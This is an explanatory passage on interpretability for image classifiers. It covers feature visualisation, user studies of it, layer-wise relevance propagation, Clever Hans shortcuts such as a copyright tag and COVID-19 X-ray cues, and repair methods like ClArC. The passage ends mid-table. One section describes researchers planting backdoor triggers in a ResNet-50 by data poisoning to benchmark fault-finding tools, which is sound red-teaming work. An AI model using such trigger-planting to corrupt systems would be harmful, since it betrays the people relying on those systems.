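Activation maximisation starts from random noise and changes the pixels until a chosen unit responds strongly, whereas Zeiler and Fergus's deconvolution pictures each started from a photograph. Erhan and colleagues introduced the method in 2009. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert popularised it in *Feature Visualization* (2017), arguing that an optimised image shows what causes a unit to respond, while a photograph also contains things that merely accompany the cause. Later experiments tested how much people learn from these images.

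### Climbing from noise

Ordinary training keeps the images fixed and adjusts the weights. Activation maximisation keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image x to raise the unit's activation f(x). *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes each step as

x ← x + η·∂f/∂x

where η sets the size of the step. The climb can only be expected to reach a local peak, so another starting image may lead to a different result.

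Without further constraints, the image usually looks like noise, even though the unit responds to it very strongly. Olah and colleagues do not fully understand why. They suspect the noise comes from strides and pooling, which put checkerboard patterns into the gradient, and they think it is closely related to adversarial examples.

A small example shows how a climb can end in a pattern that has little to do with the unit's normal work. Take an image whose columns, each one pixel wide, alternate between brightness a and brightness b, and a unit that computes f = 3a − b. In most parts of a photograph, neighbouring columns are almost equal, so f is close to 2a and the unit acts as a brightness detector. But we can also write

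f = (a + b) + 2(a − b)

so the unit responds twice as strongly to a difference between columns as to their total brightness. Each step of the climb therefore adds more stripe than brightness. If we subtract ½(a² + b²) to stop the values from growing forever, the best image has a = 3 and b = −1. This is a harsh stripe, although the unit spends its time on photographs measuring brightness.

### What each remedy does

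Most versions of the method maximise

f(x) − λR(x)

where R is a penalty for unrealistic images and λ sets its weight. A smoothness penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. In the example, also subtracting (a − b)² moves the best image to a = 1.4 and b = 0.6, which is mostly plain brightness. Blurring the image at every step works in a similar way.

Both remedies also suppress genuine detail. For example, if another unit detects fine edges by computing f = a − b, the same smoothness penalty reduces the contrast in its best image from 2 to 0.4.

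Shifting the image at random by a few pixels before each step removes patterns that excite the unit only in one exact position. Olah and colleagues also rotate the image by up to 5 degrees and rescale it by up to 5%. In the stripe example, a shift of one column swaps a and b. The average of f over the two positions is a + b, which is highest for a uniform image with a = b = 1.

Olah and colleagues also made the program adjust waves instead of pixels. Any image is a sum of waves, from coarse to fine, and they scaled the waves so that the fine ones change slowly. In the example, a + b is the coarse wave and a − b is the fine one. If we scale the fine wave by 0.1, each step changes it only a hundredth as much as before, because the scaling reduces both the slope and the effect of the step to a tenth. The peak stays where it was, but a climb that stops early ends at a smoother image. Olah and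 colleagues stopped after 2,560 steps. They could not tell whether the scaling only speeds up the climb or also leads it to different peaks.

This recipe fails on many newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used it on a vision transformer to make ten images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. On average, high-frequency patterns were much stronger in these images than in photographs. They report that adding more random transformations doesn't solve the problem.

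Their own method, MACO, fixes the strength of every wave at its average over a large set of photographs. The climb can change only the phases, which determine where the crests of each wave fall:

x = F⁻¹(r·e^{iφ})

Here r holds the fixed strengths, φ holds the phases, and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels. In the stripe example, suppose photographs typically have a + b = 2 and a difference of 0.2 between columns, in either direction. The climb can then change only the direction, so the best image is a = 1.1, b = 0.9, and the difference can't grow however long the climb lasts. Fel and colleagues let the phases vary because people recognise objects mainly by phase.

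MACO gives every image the spectrum of an average photograph, whatever the unit responds to, so part of the natural look comes from the photographs rather than the network. One of the scores that Fel and colleagues use to compare methods is higher for images that resemble photographs of the class, so it measures plausibility rather than fidelity. Methods that search only among the outputs of a trained image generator produce the most realistic pictures, but they make it even harder to separate the network's contribution from the generator's.

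### Asking people to predict a unit's response

If an image explains a unit, it should help people predict what the unit will do. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on feature maps from Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly excited a feature map and nine that had the opposite effect, then decided which of two new photographs would also excite it. The reference images were either synthesised with Olah and colleagues' method or photographs from ImageNet. In the first experiment, ten people judged 45 feature maps, and some trials had no reference images. In the second, 23 people judged 80 feature maps between them.

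In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested more directly whether optimised images show what causes a unit to activate. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so photographs may not reveal which of the two excites a unit, while an optimised image might. Participants saw two copies of a photograph that excited a unit, each with a square covering a different part, and were asked which copy excited the unit more. The study involved 323 crowdworkers and two of the researchers, and the main comparison had 50 crowdworkers for each type of reference image.

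The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score 50%.

| Task | Synthetic images | Photographs | No images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the exciting photograph (10 people) | 82 | 92 | close to 50 |
| The same task (23 people, 18 reference images) | 72 | 91 | not tested |
| Choose the covered copy that excites the unit more (50 workers per condition) | 68 | 66–67 | 60 |

On the first task, the synthetic images clearly helped, but photographs helped more and were far easier to produce. People were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs when they answered correctly. Familiarity with neural networks had no significant effect, and choosing feature maps known for their clear pictures made little difference.

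Photographs may have had an unfair advantage as explanations, because the questions were about photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that the main purpose of an explanation is to account for a network's behaviour on natural inputs. They also found that the synthetic images excited units about ten times as strongly as the photographs did, so these images show units in a state that ordinary inputs rarely produce. When they stopped the optimisation at a natural level of activation, the images showed hardly anything meaningful.

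On the covering task, photographs no longer had an advantage, but the synthetic images had no significant advantage either. People scored 60% from the photograph alone, without any reference images, and the synthetic images added eight points. A simple rule, picking the copy whose main object is uncovered, scored 63%. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores, since the two researchers who had designed the task scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the workers. But the covering squares were all 90 pixels across, so knowing more precisely what excites a unit could not improve a person's score.

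### Different paths to the same output

The synthetic images may help so little because the network processes them differently from photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this in an unaltered Inception-V1. They made synthetic images for its output units, one per class, and compared the activations in every earlier layer with those from photographs of the same class. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0.

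For about the first two-thirds of the layers, the synthetic images scored roughly 0, meaning that a synthetic image of a cat produced activations no more like those of a real cat photograph than a photograph of a pizza would. The similarity rose only in the last third. A synthetic image can therefore excite the "cat" output while producing activations in most layers that are unlike those produced by photographs of cats.

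Differences in the earliest layers would not matter much, because these layers respond to edges and colours, and a good picture of a cat could have unusual edges and colours. The mismatch is more serious in the middle layers, which Olah and colleagues had described as responding to parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues tested only one network and one way of making the images. MACO's images might do better because they have the frequency spectrum of natural images, but the network could still process them differently from natural images.

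Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what any such image can guarantee. Suppose the climb works perfectly and finds the most and least exciting images, along with the activation each one produces. Now consider two units that look at two pixels, a and b, with brightness between 0 and 1:

f₁ = 0.9a + 0.1b

f₂ = 0.1a + 0.9b

Both units have their highest activation, 1, when both pixels are white and their lowest, 0, when both are black, so their visualisations are identical. But when pixel a is white and pixel b is black, the first unit's activation is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1. No one could tell from the visualisations alone whether a unit's response to that input will be strong or weak.

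The theorem extends this to much broader classes of function, including neural networks. For any rule that turns the two images into predictions, there is a network with exactly those images for which the rule's largest error is at least half of the unit's range, so the rule does no better in the worst case than always guessing the midpoint. The images guarantee accurate predictions only under very strong assumptions, such as that the unit is a linear function of a single number.

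This is a worst-case result, and trained networks may be easier to interpret. Borowski and colleagues' participants predicted activations far better than chance, although they had several images and an easier question. But the theorem does mean that the images can't serve as proof. Even if every visualisation of a unit shows dogs, other things could also excite it. Someone with access to the weights can also alter a network so that its visualisations show something unrelated while its outputs on photographs hardly change.

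### Searching for planted faults

An engineer may not need to predict every activation if the images reveal what is wrong with a network. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested whether images can do this by planting 12 faults in a ResNet-50, so they knew what the images should reveal. To do so, they briefly retrained the network on data in which a small share of the images had a trigger and a wrong label.

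Four of the twelve triggers were small pictures pasted into a photograph, such as a smiley face that made the network answer "bullfrog". These worked at least 92% of the time. Another four were visual styles, such as the texture of elephant skin, applied to the whole image. The last four were everyday objects in the photograph, such as a fork, which made the network answer "cicada" about 31% of the time. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 points.

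Casper and colleagues used nine methods to make images that might reveal the triggers. Unlike saliency maps, these methods don't require a photograph that already contains the trigger. For each method, 100 people looked at ten images per fault and chose the trigger from eight options, so random guesses would be right 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods together.

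| Method | What the search adjusts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency-space images of the wrong class's output unit | The waves in a whole image | Among the worst |
| Frequency-space images of ten inner units | The waves in a whole image | Among the worst |
| TABOR | A patch, with penalties on its size | Among the worst |
| CPPN images of ten inner units | A small network that draws the image | Intermediate |
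| Adversarial patch | The pixels of a patch on a photograph | Intermediate |
| CPPN images of the wrong class's output unit | A small network that draws the image | Among the best |
| Robust feature-level adversaries (two versions) | An image generator that makes the patch | Among the best |
| SNAFUE | The choice of a real photograph to use as a patch | Among the best |

Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that the best method led people to the right trigger 49% of the time, almost four times the rate for guessing. No method worked for the visual styles. People scored highest when shown all the images together, but the margin was not statistically significant.

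The program optimised both the frequency-space and CPPN images of the output unit to excite the same network's unit for the wrong class. It represented the image differently in each method, and the frequency-space method was among the worst while the CPPN method was among the best. So the picture depends heavily on a choice that has nothing to do with the network. Images of inner units did worse than images of the output unit. Casper and colleagues suggest that a network usually recognises a trigger through many units together, and that pictures of single units mostly show irrelevant features.

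Most of the successful methods also searched for a patch that would make the network misclassify other photographs, rather than for the image that most excites a unit. That target is close to the definition of the fault.

Real debugging is probably harder than this test, because planted faults tend to produce unusually strong links between a trigger and an answer, and an engineer doesn't have a list of eight options. The benchmark also doesn't compare synthesised images with high-scoring ordinary photographs, which did so well in Borowski and colleagues' experiments. An engineer who sorted photographs by their score for "cicada" might have noticed the forks without synthesising anything.

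The 2024 competition was for better methods on the same network. Yun and colleagues set a new record by fine-tuning an image generator to produce patches. Entrants also had to name four secret triggers without being given options. Yun and colleagues found all four (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), as did Nicolson, whose method produces words instead of images.

Both of these entries compared the faulty network with a clean one, which an engineer looking for an unknown fault may not have. Tagade and Rumbelow, whose entry was closest to ordinary activation maximisation, identified three of the four secret triggers, but MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the competition's web page, lists their entry last of the four on the main task. They found that maximising the score for a class alone tended to bring out its ordinary features and hide the trigger. No method could recover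 triggers that were visual styles.

### Using the images to form hypotheses

Defenders of these images can accept most of this evidence, because they treat the images as hypotheses to check by other means. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that feature visualisation alone would never give a fully satisfactory understanding. They describe a unit whose optimised image showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. They then generated several images for the same unit, adding a term to the objective that favoured differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so fur seemed a better guess. Photographs that excited the unit broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur.

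The extra term can itself introduce irrelevant details, including eyes, so the check against photographs was essential. Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend using the images only together with other methods, and to explore a network rather than to confirm a claim about it.

SNAFUE, one of the methods in Casper and colleagues' benchmark, automates both guessing which images will mislead a network and checking those guesses. It first synthesises ten patches that push the network towards a chosen wrong answer. It then searches about 265,000 real images for those that produce similar activations, pastes the 300 closest into photographs, and keeps the ten that mislead the network most. One result showed that pasting a picture of a cat onto a photograph of a photocopier can make a network answer "printer".

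Casper and colleagues ran SNAFUE on 5,000 pairs of easily confused classes. Of the 50,000 real patches it selected, 6.9% produced the intended wrong answer at least half the time. For patches cut from photographs of the wrong class itself, the figure was 10.4%, but an engineer would learn little from these because they show part of the very object the network wrongly reports.

This defence depends on what else the engineer could have used. If the available data contain the feature that excites a unit, looking through photographs takes less work and, in Borowski and colleagues' experiments, is more informative. Synthesis is more useful when the data lack that feature, for example when it is a pasted trigger that someone else planted.

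### Recent uses, and the missing step to training

*SALVE* (2025) extends the method to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. It aims to picture features that may be spread over many units, which could help with the problem Casper and colleagues found when they pictured inner units one at a time. *SALVE* still relies on a smoothness penalty and random transformations. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to make one image for all the units that contributed to a prediction, as a step towards explaining the prediction in words.

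*Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) applies activation maximisation to network-based models that predict activity in the human visual cortex. Researchers can then show the optimised images to a person in a brain scanner, to test them on a brain that was not used in the optimisation.

These three studies use the images to interpret features, predictions and brain responses, while the earlier experiments only tested how informative the images were. Even Casper and colleagues left removing the faults to future work. An engineer who learned about the forks could correct the labels and retrain the network, but the benchmark did not test whether that would work.

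However, training can improve the images. Fel and colleagues note that noisy patterns are less common in the visualisations of adversarially trained networks, which fits the link with adversarial examples. Geirhos and colleagues suggest building networks with a simpler structure, such as more nearly linear units, to make their visualisations more reliable.

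## The horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag

Attributions explain a single answer, unlike the images in the previous section, which show what activates a unit in general. In a well-known case, heatmaps of attributions showed that an image classifier was recognising horses partly by a copyright tag in the corner of the photographs. That classifier was not a neural network, and the deep network tested alongside it hardly reacted to the tag. But deep networks have had similar faults, and researchers have tried to repair some of these faults.

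### Sharing out the score

The horse heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a classifier's output score among its inputs. LRP starts with the whole score at the output and works backwards. Each unit passes its share, called its relevance, to the units below in proportion to what each of them contributed. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, give the rule, which in slightly different notation is

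R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j

where R_j is the relevance of unit j in the upper layer and z_ij is the contribution of unit i to it, usually i's activation times the connecting weight. Relevance is neither created nor lost on the way down, so the relevances of all the pixels add up to the score.

Suppose a toy horse detector has two inputs: s measures how horse-like the shape in the middle of the picture is, and t measures how clearly a tag shows in the corner. It computes

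f = 2·ReLU(s + 2t) + ReLU(4s − t)

At s = 1 and t = 3, the hidden activations are 7 and 1, so f = 14 + 1 = 15.

| Hidden unit | Activation | Relevance | Passed to s | Passed to t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(s + 2t) | 7 | 14 | 2 | 12 |
| ReLU(4s − t) | 1 | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| Total | | 15 | 6 | 9 |

In the first unit, s contributed 1 and t contributed 6, so they split the 14 in that ratio. In the second, s contributed 4 and t contributed −3. The negative relevance means the tag counted against "horse" there.

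The gradient at this point is (6, 3), so a gradient map would rank the shape first. LRP ranks the tag first because the tag contributed 9 of the 15 points. Each relevance here equals the gradient times the input (6 × 1 and 3 × 3). The basic rule always gives gradient times input for a ReLU network without biases.

The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 10 and −9.9, their sum is 0.1, and a relevance of 1 is split into shares of 100 and −99. A common remedy adds a constant ε to the size of the denominator. With ε = 1, the shares become about 9.1 and −9, but most of the relevance is lost because they add up to only 0.09. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, got their best heatmaps for the horse classifier with ε = 100, even though this breaks the requirement that relevance add up. They judged the maps by replacing the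 most relevant parts of the image description first and measuring how quickly the score fell.

LRP can still miss an important cue. In the cow detector from the first section, the grass unit is inactive when the image shows a meadow, so LRP, like the gradient, gives the grass no relevance.

### The tag

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare classifiers on 20 classes of object. Bach and colleagues tested two classifiers on it. The first used Fisher vectors, an older technique that describes small patches of an image with fixed formulas, summarises how they differ from typical patches, and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The second was a deep convolutional network trained first on ImageNet and then on PASCAL VOC photographs. The table gives average precision, a score that is 100 when a classifier ranks every photograph containing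 the object above every photograph without it.

| Class | Fisher vectors | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Sheep | 49.6 | 74.0 |
| Boat | 70.9 | 77.2 |
| Horse | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| Average of all 20 classes | 60.0 | 72.1 |

The Fisher vector classifier performed far worse than the deep network on most classes but almost as well on horses. Its heatmaps showed why. For some horse photographs, nearly all the relevance lay in the bottom left corner, which contained a small copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, all of them from one website of horse pictures. The deep network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider instead.

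The two sets of heatmaps came from different variants of LRP, which may explain part of the visual contrast. Editing the photographs gave more direct evidence. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's output stayed virtually the same. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a green meadow, the Fisher vector classifier classified the image as a horse. Across the test set, the Fisher vector classifier also recognised a considerably larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones, while the tag made little difference to the deep network.

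Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons for the contrast. The Fisher vector classifier describes several areas of the image separately, so it can easily give a large weight to something that always appears in the same corner. The deep network had already learned from ImageNet, a larger and more varied set of photographs that includes zebras and sorrel horses. Because the two models also differed in their training data, the comparison doesn't show that depth alone protects a classifier from relying on such a tag.

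Bach and colleagues recommended responding to such a heatmap by choosing another model or adding photographs so that the tag no longer predicts the class. Test accuracy gave no reason to do either, because the test photographs had the same tags as the training photographs.

### Sorting thousands of heatmaps

Nobody can read a heatmap for every photograph in a large dataset. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups the heatmaps so that a person has to inspect only a few groups. For each class, it works as follows:

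1. Compute a heatmap for every photograph.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to a common size, such as 20 × 20.
3. Link each heatmap to the few others that are most like it.
4. Use the links to estimate how many separate groups there are, and show these groups to a person.

Step 4 uses the graph Laplacian, L = D − W. The matrix W records the strength of each link between heatmaps, and the diagonal matrix D holds the total strength of each heatmap's links. Suppose there are four heatmaps, with the first linked to the second and the third linked to the fourth, both with strength 1. The eigenvalues of L are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the number of zeros is the number of separate groups. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins the second heatmap to the third, the eigenvalues become about 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1. Only one is exactly zero, but the jump from the second to the third still indicates two groups.

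SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse images. In one, the relevance lay on the horse and rider, and in another, on the wooden hurdles of show-jumping courses. The other two contained the copyright tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. Grouping the photographs themselves did not isolate the tag, because the tag covers few pixels and the groups followed colour and composition.

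SpRAy also exposed a fault in the deep network. The network needs square inputs, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had filled out each photograph by repeating the pixels at its edges. For aeroplanes, this usually produced plain blue strips, and the network had learned to treat these as a sign of an aeroplane. Filling the edges differently strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had earlier looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes and missed this.

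### Deciding that a cue is wrong

A group of heatmaps shows that a classifier treats some photographs alike, but not whether it should. Bach and colleagues thought it made perfect sense for the Fisher vector classifier to recognise trains by their rails and dining tables by the tableware. They treated its use of water to recognise boats as a weakness, since a boat can be on land. When Lapuschkin and colleagues gave the classifier a photograph of a shipwreck on land, it classified the image as an aeroplane. The heatmaps for rails and water both highlight the surroundings, and a person who knows the classifier's purpose has to judge which cue is acceptable.

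The same problem arose when Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, extended SpRAy to ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Clever Hans was a Berlin horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language, and researchers use the name for classifiers that are right for the wrong reason. They scored each class by how sharply its heatmaps separated into groups, so that a person could check the most suspicious classes first. The laptop class ranked near the top because it contained many near-identical computer-drawn laptops.

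For "swimming trunks", the two most distinct groups were good pictures of trunks, but the third contained men's bare chests, which Anders and colleagues judged to be an unwanted cue. Some classes with very low scores also contained suspicious cues. The researchers conclude that the ranking is useful for deciding where to look, but that a person must make the final decision.

In the horse case, the heatmap marked a location. People recognised the object there as a copyright tag, decided that it had nothing to do with horses, and tested its effect by editing photographs. Nobody had suspected the tag beforehand, but one success doesn't show how often heatmaps find unsuspected faults. The next section covers that question.

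### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 accurately from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks learn. Their first dataset combined 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from one American hospital with 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, taken mostly from figures in scientific papers and other online sources. Any systematic difference between the two sources thus predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

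The networks did very well on new X-rays from the sources they had trained on, but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues measured performance by the area under the ROC curve. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure and a perfect classifier scores 1, so a perfect classifier that lost half its advantage over guessing would score 0.75.

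Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also did much worse on the first dataset, even though the Spanish images came from a single region. Simpler models had the same problem, and so did networks trained with stricter labels, which counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

To see which parts of the image mattered, DeGrave and colleagues used expected gradients instead of LRP. This method takes the gradient at points along paths from ordinary X-rays to the one being explained, multiplies each gradient by the difference between the two X-rays, and averages the results. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, as they should, but they also highlighted the image's corners and edges, the diaphragm, and the letters marking the patient's left or right side, which differed in style between the two sources.

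DeGrave and colleagues then tested the letters by swapping them between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. This divided the network's odds of COVID-19 for the first by about 280 and multiplied those for the second by about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the first score as much, and only four raised the second as much. Moving the shoulders to the top of an X-ray, where they usually appeared in the COVID-19 images, also raised the score far more than moving most random patches did. These tests covered only a few images, but the control makes it unlikely that just any small change would have had the same effect.

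The maps could reveal misleading cues that testing at other hospitals would miss. A network can recognise a patient's sex, or the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body, equally well at a new hospital. If such a cue is related to COVID-19 at both hospitals, accuracy will stay high even though the network isn't detecting the disease. DeGrave and colleagues found that the difference in patients' positions carried over between their datasets, and concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

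Heatmaps can't highlight some shortcuts because they have no particular location in the image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes small networks trained to detect differences in an image's sharpness or contrast. These detectors found both differences between the positive and negative images in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three datasets assembled by medical professionals. This supports DeGrave and colleagues' main recommendation, to collect better data rather than repair the networks.

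### Removing the cue from the network

Collecting new data is not always possible, so Anders and colleagues developed class artifact compensation (ClArC) to repair an existing network. It needs one set of examples with the unwanted cue and one without. These sets can come from SpRAy's groups or from a person who already knows about the cue.

A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer. A vector v of length 1, perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, estimates how the cue appears in that layer. ClArC can then use v in either of two ways.

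The projective version, P-ClArC, leaves the network's weights alone and inserts an extra step after the layer, which replaces the activations x by

x′ = x − (v·x − v·z)·v

where z is the average of the activations without the cue. This gives every image the same amount of v as an average clean image. Suppose a layer has two activations, one for horses and one for tags, and z = (0, 0). If v = (0, 1), an image with activations (0.2, 0.9) becomes (0.2, 0), and the tag has gone. But if the estimate is tilted to v = (0.6, 0.8), a clean horse at (1, 0) becomes (0.64, −0.48) and loses over a third of its horse signal.

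Anders and colleagues had this problem with photographs of stoles. The pictures in one suspicious group had rounded corners, but they all also showed the same woman in the same blue stole. The researchers could not use these examples to separate the corners from the stole, and in a late layer the repair mostly reduced the relevance of the stole.

The augmentative version, A-ClArC, retrains the network with the cue added to examples from all classes, either as pixels or as a shift along v, so that the cue no longer predicts the label. Neither version acts directly on the attributions, as the training penalties in a later section do.

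### Before and after the repair

The clearest results come from handwritten digits. Anders and colleagues trained ten networks, each on data in which 20% of the examples of one digit had a distinctive colour. All ten scored about 99% on similar test data. When every test digit had that colour, some networks lost little accuracy, but the worst fell to 10%, no better than guessing. After retraining with A-ClArC, all ten scored close to 99% on the coloured digits too. P-ClArC also improved accuracy on coloured digits, though less consistently. Removing a random direction made accuracy much worse, so the gain depended on removing a meaningful one.

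The results on ImageNet were mixed. Anders and colleagues compared each repaired network with one given the same extra training on unmodified photographs, and tested both with the cue pasted onto every photograph. A jigsaw pattern made the comparison network's accuracy collapse, while the repaired network still scored about 50%. The repair also clearly helped with Chinese characters printed across pictures of cartons. It made little or no difference for a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks and for two small marks near the edges of photographs, which had hardly affected the original network. Accuracy on ordinary photographs did not visibly fall in any of these cases.

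The medical example used photographs of skin lesions. Coloured plasters appeared only beside harmless moles, so a network could learn to associate plasters with harmless lesions. It might then classify a cancer as harmless because there was a plaster beside it. The network was 82.15% accurate on test images. Anders and colleagues estimated the plaster's direction in three layers, added it to the activations for every image, and then applied P-ClArC. The table shows the average probability that the network gave to the correct class and to "mole".

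| Layer | Class | Unaltered | Direction added | After P-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | correct class | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| Input | mole | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| 4 | correct class | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| 4 | mole | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| 10 | correct class | 0.97 | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| 10 | mole | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The recovery is weak evidence that the repair works on real plasters, because P-ClArC cancels any shift along v, whatever v represents, and the test added exactly that shift. At the input layer, adding v made "mole" less likely, so v cannot have represented the plaster properly there, yet P-ClArC still raised the probability of the correct class from 0.38 to 0.83. The figures also come mostly from images the network was trained on.

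Anders and colleagues recognised that this test depends on the direction being correct, so they also checked heatmaps of real photographs. The repair in layer 10 reduced the relevance of the plasters and increased that of the moles. They did not report accuracy on real lesions with plasters beside them, which a doctor would need to know.

They did count changed answers for a network that classified faces as male or female with 94.02% accuracy. The network used shirt collars as a sign of a man, and P-ClArC removed the direction that represented collars in layer 10.

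| Correct class | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 8.4% | 0.4% |
| Female | 3.1% | 0.9% |

Overall accuracy fell because the network had been right far more often than wrong, so the repair could spoil more answers than it could correct. A successful repair can also lower accuracy, but the heatmaps suggest this one was imprecise. It suppressed uncovered ears along with the collars, and it often failed to suppress collars on women, because the examples used to find the direction were all men.

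Anders and colleagues say that P-ClArC cannot make a network generalise better, because the weights never adapt to use other features. A-ClArC can improve generalisation, and the best evidence is the experiment with coloured digits. Anders and colleagues had added the colours themselves and knew which digits had them, so the heatmaps did not cause that improvement. On ImageNet, the heatmaps helped to find the cues, people chose which ones to remove, and the retraining data made the network less dependent on them.

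### Models trained without labels

A model can also be right for the wrong reason when its training data have no labels. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) examines models that learn what normal examples look like and flag unusual ones. It compares heatmaps with annotations of the pixels that were actually abnormal. Every model it examined sometimes flagged an anomaly because of the wrong pixels, and each did so in its own way.

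*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) uses explanation methods built on LRP and reports that such faults are widespread in models trained without labels. These faults can spread further than the horse classifier's did, because developers build many other systems on these models.

The anomaly study also tested a simple repair. Combining several of the faulty detectors reduced the problem and gave better results. The heatmaps had revealed the fault and helped to measure it, but the repair did not require anyone to identify the misleading cues.

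## Saliency maps tested on networks with known faults

When a map highlights something odd, like the copyright tag in the horse photographs, the classifier may rely on it, or the map may be wrong. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) wrote that no experiment they could think of could distinguish a faulty network from a faulty attribution method. Other researchers avoided this problem by deliberately damaging networks or planting shortcuts in the training data, so they knew in advance what a good map should show.

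### From a gradient to a map

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used the simplest map, the size of the gradient at each pixel, to show which parts of a photograph mattered for a given class. If f is the class score and x the image, the map is

M(x) = |∂f/∂x|

A common variant multiplies the gradient by the input, giving x·∂f/∂x. In a linear model this is exactly what each input adds to the score. But a pixel with the value 0 always gets 0 on the map, however important it is to the network. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that if black is 0, the map for a black ball on a white background won't show the ball, even if the network recognises it correctly.

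Sundararajan and colleagues were more concerned about flat stretches, where a feature has already had its full effect and the gradient is zero. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline x′ such as a black image and averages the gradient along the straight line from x′ to x:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Programs approximate the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points. The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

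We can check this on the toy network f(x, y) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − 1 at the point (2, −1), where the gradient is (1, 0), using (−2, 1) as the baseline. Along the straight line from the baseline to the point, the gradient is (0, 1) for the first half, where only y is positive, and (1, 0) for the second, where only x is positive, so its average is (0.5, 0.5). Multiplying this average by the changes in x and y, which are 4 and −2, gives attributions of 2 and −1. They add up to 1, which equals f(2, −1) − f(−2, 1) = 1 − 0.

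If the baseline is (0, 0) instead, the attributions are 2 and 0, which add up to 1 − (−1) = 2. So y gets a negative attribution with one baseline and zero with the other, and both results are complete.

SmoothGrad deals with a different problem. Smilkov and colleagues found that the gradient at a pixel can swing sharply between two images that look identical to a person. They therefore add random noise to the image, compute the gradient, and average the results over n noisy copies:

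M_smooth(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise)

Noise of 10–20% of the pixel range and about 50 copies gave the clearest maps. They judged clarity by eye, which measures plausibility.

*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a method that stops at the last convolutional layer instead of going back to the pixels. It averages the gradient of the class score over each feature map A_k to get a weight α_k, and then computes

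M_CAM = ReLU(Σ_k α_k·A_k)

Suppose one feature map responds to faces, with activation 4 in the top left and weight 0.5, and another responds to grass, with activation 2 along the bottom and weight −0.25. The weighted sum is 2 in the top left and −0.5 along the bottom, and the ReLU sets the negative value to 0 in the heatmap. The heatmap is coarse because a typical last layer has a 7 × 7 grid for an image of 224 × 224 pixels, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels.

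Guided backpropagation sends a signal back through a ReLU only if the unit was on and the signal is positive. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map to get finer detail than Grad-CAM gives alone.

The cow detector from the first section, h(c, g) = c − 3·ReLU(1 − g) + 1, shows how much the choice can matter. For a cow in a meadow (c = 1, g = 2), the attributions are:

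| Method | Cow | Grass |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 0 |
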